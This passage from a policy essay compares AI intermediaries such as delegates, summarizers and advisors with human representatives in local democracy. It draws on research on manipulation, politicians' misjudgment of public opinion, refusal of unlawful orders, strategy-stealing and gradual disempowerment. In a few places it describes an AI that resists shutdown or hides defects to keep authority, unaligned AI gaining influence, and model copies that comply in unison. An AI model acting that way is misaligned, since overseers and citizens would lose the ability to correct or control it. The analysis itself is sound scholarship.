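We can't tell from the outcome whether the influence was legitimate. Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence can seem desirable if one changes the story about Bob but keeps all the numbers the same. A tutor who gets a bored student to love mathematics also changes what the student wants, and the student is glad afterward.

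Carroll and colleagues propose allowing a system to influence someone only if she would be at least as satisfied with its behavior as with its doing nothing, under both her current preferences and any she could come to have. Giving her accurate bus ridership figures would often pass this test. An assistant that slipped one-sided phrases into her comment would probably fail, because she would have objected before using it, even if she liked the result later. However, the test is too strict for politics, because it could block even a good argument from reaching a resident who is proud of never changing her mind.

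A less strict test would be whether she would accept the way the advisor changed her mind, regardless of the result, if she knew exactly how it had worked. She could accept learning a fact she had missed, but hardly a bias that works even on people who reject the suggestions. Warnings did not protect Williams-Ceci's participants, so besides knowing about the influence, she needs something practical to compare the advice with, such as an advisor from a different source or notes on what she thought before she asked.

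A neighbor who talks a resident out of supporting the buses influences her view but has no part in what happens to it afterward. A model that runs the whole chain affects what she wants, how her delegate words it, whether the summary mentions it and what the official hears. When the outcome depends more on the model's default than on what residents would conclude from their own experience, it is fair to say that the model has replaced their judgment rather than influenced it. With four stages that share a default, this happens once each stage passes on less than about 84% of what it receives, because less than half of the residents' original view then reaches the official.

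### Rival providers and independent checks

Using a different provider at each stage limits how much any one provider can influence the outcome. If a company supplied only the official's advisor, a 10-point change in its model's default would move the budget by 1 point if each stage preserves 90% of its input, or by 3 points if each preserves 70%. A sudden change in one product is also easier to spot when rival products don't change with it, as happened with Grok.

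Competing models help less when they make the same errors. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that equally accurate models can in theory disagree about individual cases, but that standard training often doesn't produce this variety unless developers aim for it. Mixing models in one discussion doesn't guarantee balance either. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics. When a model debated a copy of itself, it settled into its own habits. In mixed pairs, Claude Haiku drew other models strongly toward its habits, while GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence. Much of what spread was style, but one model could still dominate discussions in a city that mixed several companies' delegates.

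An independent check needs a standard that doesn't come from a similar model. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model to grade others, the grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their answers correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It often overrated models from its own company even more. A city that used one language model to check another's summaries could miss errors that both models make, so it should also have people compare some summaries with the original comments.

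Publishing system prompts helps outsiders notice some changes. xAI now publishes Grok's prompts, but The Decoder points out that Grok's training data and alignment methods remain largely hidden. A provider could also retrain a model, as Taubenfeld and colleagues did, without changing its prompt.

Testing the chain as a whole would be better. An auditor could change the views of 500 simulated residents in a test copy of the chain and see how far the final recommendation moves. She could then restore their views, install the provider's latest model and run the chain again. If the new model moved the recommendation more than the change in residents' views did, the city would know it had a problem. The New York Times did something like the second half of this test with just 41 questions, though it needed access to Grok and its old prompts.

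The city could also shorten the chain by having the head of transport base her decision on a direct survey of residents, which would remove the delegates and the summarizer. If each stage passes on 70% of a change, the budget would move by 4.9 points instead of 2.4. But the residents' advisors would still have influenced the views that the survey recorded.

To measure that influence, the city would have to do as Williams-Ceci and colleagues did and ask volunteers about the budget before they consulted anything, randomly assign them to different advisors or to none, and then ask again. This would work well for a new question, such as a proposed tram line, but less well for old disputes over taxes or policing, because people who had used the same advisor for years would bring its influence into every group, including the one with no advisor.

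## Whether AI intermediaries differ from human representatives and officials

A city could run the same kind of chain without any AI. Residents would get their opinions on buses from newspapers and neighbors, a councillor would speak for them, her staff would summarize her mail, and a civil servant would recommend a figure to the head of transport. Each of these people would lose part of what residents wanted and add some views of their own. Most of us would still say the city governs itself.

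This is the best argument that AI intermediaries raise no new question about control. On this view, they would take control away only if they were much less accurate than human intermediaries, or lacked something else that keeps humans in that role under control. Accuracy is the easier of the two to check.

### How well politicians know their voters

*Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2018) uses 3,765 survey responses from candidates for American state legislatures, many of them sitting legislators, collected in 2012 and 2014. The surveys asked each politician what percentage of people in their district would agree with various policies. For 2014, the paper compares these guesses with a survey of 56,200 Americans that used almost the same wording. The last row below comes from the smaller 2012 study.

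| Policy | Actual support in the average district | Politicians' average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks for all gun sales | 84% | 48% |
| Ban on assault rifles | 57% | 39% |
| Same-sex marriage | 57% | 50% |
| Letting police question anyone they think may be in the country illegally | 38% | 50% |
| Abolishing all federal welfare programs | 9% | 32% |

On average, the politicians overestimated support for the conservative side of every issue. Republicans were further off, but Democrats made the same mistake on nearly every issue. Democrats underestimated support for background checks by 32 points and Republicans by 42. Sitting legislators and politicians in competitive districts were only slightly more accurate than others.

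These politicians were responsive but inaccurate. Their estimates rose steadily with actual support across districts, but started from the wrong level. On average, Republicans believed that their district favored same-sex marriage only when more than 70% of it did. The AI delegates that cast park votes for a quarter of the road's supporters had the same fault. They responded when residents changed their minds, but altered how much support the road needed to win.

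Broockman and Skovron suspect that politicians misjudge the public because of who contacts them. In 2008, Republicans were 39% more likely than Democrats to report that they had contacted their member of the House of Representatives to express an opinion. A legislator who judges her district by her mail therefore relies on an unrepresentative sample, even if she reads it carefully.

A legislator's staff would probably not correct her misjudgments of what constituents want. In *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018) report an August 2016 survey that asked 101 senior congressional aides to estimate constituents' support for several policies. Such aides turn letters, lobbying and research into advice on how a member should vote, and about 80% of them called constituents' opinions very or extremely important to that advice. Yet 91%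 underestimated support for background checks on gun sales, and 78% underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide. Aides with long experience did no better than newcomers. Aides' own opinions also affected their guesses, with the errors of a policy's supporters and opponents differing by 17 to 36 points, depending on the issue.

Aides who relied more on business and conservative groups for information were less accurate, though this is only a correlation. To find out whether donors change aides' minds, the researchers used a method that hides individual answers. Half of the aides saw a list of four kinds of people, such as a union representative, and said how many had given them a new perspective on a policy in the past year. The other half saw the same list plus a group that had contributed to their member's campaign. The difference between the two averages, 2.84 and 3.30, implies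 that about 45% of aides had gained a new perspective from a donor. With so few participants, however, the true figure could be close to zero.

Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues recruited only about one in ten of the aides they contacted, and both studies covered only a few issues. Polls can also exaggerate support for a policy that nobody has campaigned against. In November 2016, voters in Maine rejected a ballot measure on background checks, and voters in Nevada passed one by about a percentage point. Some of politicians' apparent ignorance may be a fair guess about how people would vote after a campaign.

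Later research has also changed the picture of how elites misjudge public opinion. The Niskanen Center's *Elites Misperceive the Public* describes a study that gave less support to the idea of a general conservative bias, but found that elites strongly tended to think the public agreed with them. This tendency is hard to fix. In *Understanding and Reducing Biases in Elite Beliefs About the Electorate*, encouraging officials not to project their own views onto voters reduced how much they overestimated support for those views, but did not make them better at identifying which side had the majority.

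AI systems could easily do better than this. Claude Opus 5.5 made much smaller errors when it predicted the results of European opinion surveys, though the figures are not directly comparable because that test covered whole countries and the American ones covered small districts. Still, a legislator who asked a current model about background checks would probably get an answer well above 48%.

One could also conclude that Americans control their legislatures less than they think, in which case matching human intermediaries would be a low standard for AI. But voters' control doesn't depend only on how accurately representatives judge their views. A member of Congress who misjudges her district still needs its votes to win another term, and her voters can compare what she did with what she promised. Whether AI intermediaries differ from human ones depends on which of these safeguards they weaken.

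### Representatives whom voters leave alone

Some voters do not try to control their representative. Mansbridge (2003), in *Rethinking Representation*, called one such arrangement "gyroscopic" representation, after the spinning device that keeps its own direction. Suppose a voter who cares about clean rivers elects a woman who has campaigned for them all her life. He does not need to threaten or instruct her. His vote changes what the legislature does by putting her in it, without changing how she behaves.

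Mansbridge (2005), in *The Fallacy of Tightening the Reins*, sets two conditions for choosing a representative and then leaving her alone. The representative must already want, for her own reasons, to do much of what the voter wants, and the voter must have good information about those reasons or about a record that reveals them. Voters should also be able to remove her easily if they chose badly. Unlike Burke's trusted representative, she claims no superior wisdom, and voters often choose her because she is like them. Mansbridge defends delegation to honest and competent civil servants on similar grounds.

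An AI delegate works in much the same way. Its developer trains dispositions into it, a resident selects it, and it then votes without further orders. The resident could even learn more about its record than about a human candidate's, because she could test it on a thousand past decisions before switching it on.

Mansbridge's first condition is harder for an AI delegate to meet. A human candidate forms her convictions over a lifetime, mostly before she runs for office. An AI delegate gets its dispositions from a company, which can change them later, as xAI did with Grok's politics. If a politician reversed her convictions overnight, it would make the news, but a resident might never notice the same change in her AI delegate.

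Gyroscopic representation also depends on voters being able to choose between candidates with different priorities. If a resident replaces a delegate that favors roads with another company's delegate that also favors roads, the switch won't change what the council does.

Mansbridge's case for leaving good representatives alone rests partly on human psychology. In one experiment she cites, people who had been solving puzzles for pleasure were paid for a while. Once the payment stopped and the experimenter left the room, they solved fewer puzzles than people who had never been paid. She concludes that close control can discourage officials who already want to do good work. This concern does not apply to a language model, because checking every one of its votes will not make it less motivated. Someone who accepts gyroscopic representation by people can therefore still demand much closer supervision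 of AI delegates.

She also warns that if representatives and officials were perfectly devoted to the public, "their very capacities would tend to incapacitate the people they served". People would leave everything to them and lose the habit of judging for themselves. To prevent this, she suggests letting citizens collect signatures to force a public hearing or an assembly of randomly chosen citizens, where officials would have to explain themselves and listen to the responses. The danger grows with the intermediary's competence, so it applies to an excellent civil service and even more to an excellent AI system.

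### Sharing the results and refusing orders

A legislator who votes for a tax usually pays it too, and if she lets a factory pollute the river, her own children may drink the water. An AI delegate loses nothing from either decision. This difference favors human representatives, but only slightly in everyday politics, because legislators tend to be richer than their voters and can avoid many of the consequences of bad policy. Congressional aides also live under the laws they help write, yet they still misjudge what the public wants. And an AI system has no personal interest in lowering its own taxes, although the company behind it does have that interest.

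Shared fate matters much more when a decision could ruin everybody. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even the cruelest states relied on people, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. Officials need food and clean air too, so they have a reason to stop before those needs go unmet.

Human officials can refuse unlawful orders, though many have not. Developers can train AI systems to refuse too, and a well-trained model might refuse more reliably than a frightened official. But a person who gives an unlawful order to AI systems faces far fewer independent decisions about whether to obey. Suppose the order needs the cooperation of 50 officials, each with a 5% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, there is a 92% chance that at least one refuses, which may be enough to expose the order. If 50 copies of one model do the same work, and each copy also has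 a 5% chance of refusing, they will tend to refuse or comply together, so the chance that at least one refuses stays near 5%.

Real officials influence one another, so 92% is too high. A model could also be far more likely to refuse than any single official, but whoever controls its training could remove that refusal from every copy at once, while no ruler can retrain 50 people overnight. The ability to refuse is therefore a reason to prefer humans. This matters most for police, soldiers and tax officials, because a resident's delegate or a tool that sorts comments rarely receives an order that could be unlawful. But civil servants who rejected every lawful policy they disliked would take control away from voters, and a widely used model could do the same on a larger scale.

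### Punishment and replacement

An AI system has no career to lose, so the threat of punishment does not deter it the way it deters an official. DeBardeleben adds that better foresight would not change this, because a system may predict that an action will cause harm and still take it. A court can fine the company that deployed the system, but the fine affects the system's behavior only if the company responds by adding better controls.

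A developer could try to build a system that cared about its own future, so that threats would work on it. DeBardeleben thinks this could backfire, since such a system might resist shutdown or hide its defects to keep its authority. At present, the possibility of punishing human intermediaries is clearly an advantage they have over AI ones.

The effect of punishment is less clear. Losing an election is the usual penalty for a politician who ignores the public, yet politicians in competitive districts knew public opinion hardly better than those in safe ones, and congressional aides showed the same pattern. Fear of punishment probably does more to prevent bribery than to make politicians better informed about public opinion.

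Replacement, which Mansbridge considers essential, is easier with AI. A city can switch off a summarizer in an evening, whereas dismissing a civil servant or voting out a popular incumbent may take years. This advantage disappears if every available product has the same faults, or if the city no longer has staff who can do the work while it looks for another product. Since humans are easier to punish and AI systems are easier to replace when neither problem applies, I don't think this difference favors either side.

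### Shared mistakes and hidden reasons

Language models tend to make the same mistakes as one another, but so do politicians. Most of the politicians in Broockman and Skovron's surveys misjudged the public in the same direction, which counts against political scientists' earlier hope that such errors would cancel out across a legislature. On background checks, a legislature of 100 such politicians would be about as wrong as its average member.

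Human errors cancel out on some questions. Every Democratic aide in the congressional survey underestimated support for repealing President Obama's health care law, and nearly every Republican aide overestimated it. A committee with aides from both parties would hear estimates on either side of the true figure. People differ in their parties, upbringing and sources of news, while a city's AI intermediaries may all run on a few similar models. Human errors are therefore more independent than AI errors, though less so than one might expect from people who have not consulted one another.

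It is less clear whether people can understand AI intermediaries as well as human ones. Voters judge a human representative by simple clues, such as her party, her previous job and the way she talks about people like them. They also know ambition and loyalty from their own lives, which helps them guess when she might let them down. Nobody has such familiarity with a language model, and the reasons a model gives for its vote may not be what produced the vote.

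Human officials can also hide their reasons, and American courts usually protect them from questions about how they reached a decision. An auditor can rerun a decision a thousand times on a copy of an AI delegate with one fact changed, but she can't ask a legislator to forget a debate and vote again. Whether human or AI intermediaries are easier to check depends on who is checking. Ordinary voters probably understand human intermediaries better, while auditors can test AI ones more thoroughly if the company gives them access.

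### Keeping a share of influence

People might accept the disadvantages of AI intermediaries if refusing to use them meant losing influence to others who did. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano examined a hopeful version of this idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has a comparable strategy that would gain them about as much flexible influence. Flexible influence is influence that people can decide later how to use.

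Suppose people control 99% of the world's resources and unaligned AI systems control 1%. If people have equally capable, loyal AI systems, those systems can invest, negotiate and defend their principals as well as the unaligned ones can. People should then keep about 99% of the influence. On this view, people stay in control by delegating to AI.

Christiano lists several ways the assumption could fail. Loyal AI systems may be harder to build than disloyal ones, which would leave people with weaker representatives. People also need food, air and physical safety, so an opponent that needs none of these can threaten them. Finally, others can manipulate people into giving up what they have.

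People also care about things other than future influence. If they put only a tenth of their resources into gaining it, while the unaligned systems put in everything, people would be competing with 9.9 units of resources against 1, and the unaligned systems would end up with about 9% of the influence instead of 1%. In the comments on the post, Christiano added that some people may hand their resources to an unaligned AI system because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

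Wei Dai, who commented on the post, saw a deeper conflict. People make mistakes that an ideal strategist would avoid, so an AI system that respects its user's wishes will carry out some of those mistakes and lose ground to systems that answer to nobody. Christiano replied that a loyal system would act on a broad wish, such as making money while keeping the user in control of the company and its profits, rather than a narrow one, such as starting a car company. The system could then choose the best strategy itself and leave the user to decide how to use the proceeds.

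This might keep people competitive, but it makes their control hard to verify. Christiano acknowledges that the user may be unable to tell whether she is in control. She would depend on her AI system to tell her, like the simulated users who approved deals based on their own agents' accounts of the bargaining.

### When institutions no longer need people

Strategy-stealing is about how people could keep their current share of influence, but Kulveit and colleagues are more concerned with why people have that share. About 60% of American GDP pays for labor, and consumers have money to spend mainly because they can do useful work. If AI systems do that work instead, people can lose their share of influence even if no unaligned system outwits them. Suppose a household earns $60,000 a year from work and $3,000 from savings. If its wages disappear, a perfectly loyal AI agent that doubles the return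 on its savings will still leave it with only $6,000 a year.

The same reasoning applies to political influence, which is why Kulveit and colleagues do not think it is enough to align each AI system with its designers' intentions. Human officials, unlike AI intermediaries, are part of the public whose cooperation a government needs, a difference that no test of a single intermediary could detect. Replacing one council assistant with software leaves this dependence on the public almost unchanged, but a country that replaces all its clerks, police and soldiers loses most of it.

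Not all AI intermediaries make the state less dependent on people. A delegate for the nurse who works nights replaces nobody, since no one would have spoken for her at the town meeting. But a system that drafts regulations or decides benefit claims replaces the people who did that work, even if it makes better decisions than they did. Judged by this effect, the nurse's delegate could threaten popular control less than an excellent automated tax office would, even if the delegate is unreliable.

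A defender of delegation can reply that states already serve many people whose labor they don't need. Rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners, who vote in large numbers but mostly neither work nor fight. Norway became wealthy from oil after 1969 and remained a democracy, helped by parties, courts and a free press that were already strong. On this argument, rights and institutions that people establish while the state still needs them can outlast that need. For instance, citizens could secure a legal claim to part of the profits from AI and vote to keep it.

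These examples are encouraging, but neither shows how a state would treat a whole population whose work it did not need. Pensioners have working relatives, and today's workers expect to become pensioners themselves. Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals, ministries and army. A legal claim also needs somebody to enforce it, and if AI systems enforce it, the claim is only as secure as the rules about who may change their instructions.

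The reply shows that people would not automatically lose their influence, and that much depends on when they act. While a government still relies on human police and clerks, those workers and their unions can insist on conditions for replacing them, such as requiring that the new systems refuse unlawful orders and that no single office can retrain the systems alone. Once the workers have all been replaced, citizens could still ask for the same conditions but could no longer back up the request by withholding their work.
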